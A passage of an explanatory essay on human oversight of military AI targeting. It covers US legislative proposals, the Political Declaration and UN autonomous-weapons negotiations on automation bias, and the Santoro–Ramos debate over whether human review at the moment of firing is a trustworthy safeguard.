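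The records would help most with hidden policy changes, since an investigator could use them to learn why a truck was on the list. For a modern model, though, the recorded "logic" may be only a version number and a score. The bill also keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", although the new requirements make it somewhat more definite.

Money may be a bigger problem. The committee wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that these systems work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The office might then have to approve systems on the basis of the supplier's tests.

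The committee's approval did not make any of this law. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still called for such rules in the final bill, and Congress had not enacted one by early December.

### Promises between states

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by late 2024. Under the declaration, people who use or approve military AI should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, but it is not binding, and no outside body checks whether the training happens or works.

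A UN group of government experts has been drafting rules on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says that states should take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". That clause doesn't specify the measures, but elsewhere the draft calls for realistic testing, training and interfaces that people can understand. It also says that states should review modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon finds, selects and attacks targets, but a series of small changes could escape that review.

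The draft applies only to autonomous weapons. Nobody approves each target such a weapon attacks, so the clause on automation bias would mainly apply to the commander who decides to use it and anyone supervising it. The rules would not cover analysts who confirm Maven's yellow boxes.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript of a session that week, one delegation considered the provisions on automation bias and on reviewing modifications particularly important. Human Rights Watch (2026) also wanted to keep the references to preventing bias. In March, Stop Killer Robots had argued in *Box IV* (2026) that the whole section should become binding.

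The chair of a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons removed one paragraph to reach consensus, according to the transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting the following week, shows that Russia supported human control over these weapons but wanted each state to choose its form. Under that approach, a state could count almost any procedure as control.

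In November the convention's members gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said existing law was enough.

### Whether to rely on human review at all

Some critics think these measures address the wrong part of the process. Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that last-minute human override is the least trustworthy safeguard in fast, lethal situations.

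Santoro imagines that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. A soldier who sees such a van has to judge it by its movements, its timing and whatever else seems odd. If those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model. If the situation is too new for the model, Santoro sees no reason to expect better from a tired person with seconds to decide.

Any rule for attacking vans must also balance the risk of missing threats against the risk of killing civilians. Santoro wants military leaders to set that balance in advance, because soldiers under fire would each set it differently. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as a drift in the pattern of attacks, instead of second-guessing individual decisions.

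Limits on use also reduce the need for last-minute judgment, because they don't depend on anyone's attention at the moment of firing. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would rule out attacks on civilian vans that fighters are using. The restriction would mean giving up some lawful attacks, and an enemy could exploit it by travelling in ordinary vehicles.

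In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former Army Ranger platoon leader, argues for human judgment at the point of firing. He describes a 2009 battle in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were approaching. Ramos authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

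Ramos thinks software might have helped by flagging contradictions in those reports, and he accepts that autonomous weapons may work in open skies or at sea. He objects to letting them decide in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers judge which by reading intent and context. Ramos argues that AI only compares the scene with learned patterns, and that more data will not give it judgment.

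His own story supports Santoro's argument, since an experienced officer with several sources still chose wrongly. The child is a stronger example. Santoro answers that useful cues can go into a model, but this requires many past cases in which somebody found out what the person was actually doing. In war, finding out is often impossible. But soldiers seldom find out either, so their confidence in reading a scene may also be misplaced.

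Santoro's argument is strongest when the operator has seconds to decide and no information that the machine lacks, as when a ship's crew faces a missile. It is weaker for a planner checking a building listed in an old database, because she has time to order a new image. Stanislav Petrov had only minutes, but he could check with the radar operators.

Relying on design also makes each setting matter more, because a wrong threshold affects every unit that uses it, whereas individual reviewers make different mistakes. In the earlier example, analysts' rejections jumped after the change, which gave a warning. Without reviewers, the people monitoring the system would need another way to notice the extra mistakes.

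Santoro wants leaders to decide beforehand how much risk to civilians is tolerable. Israel's military command made such a decision in October 2023, when it loosened its limits on civilian deaths, and the public learned of the order more than a year later. If design were to replace much of human review, legislators would need to hear about such decisions while they could still change them.
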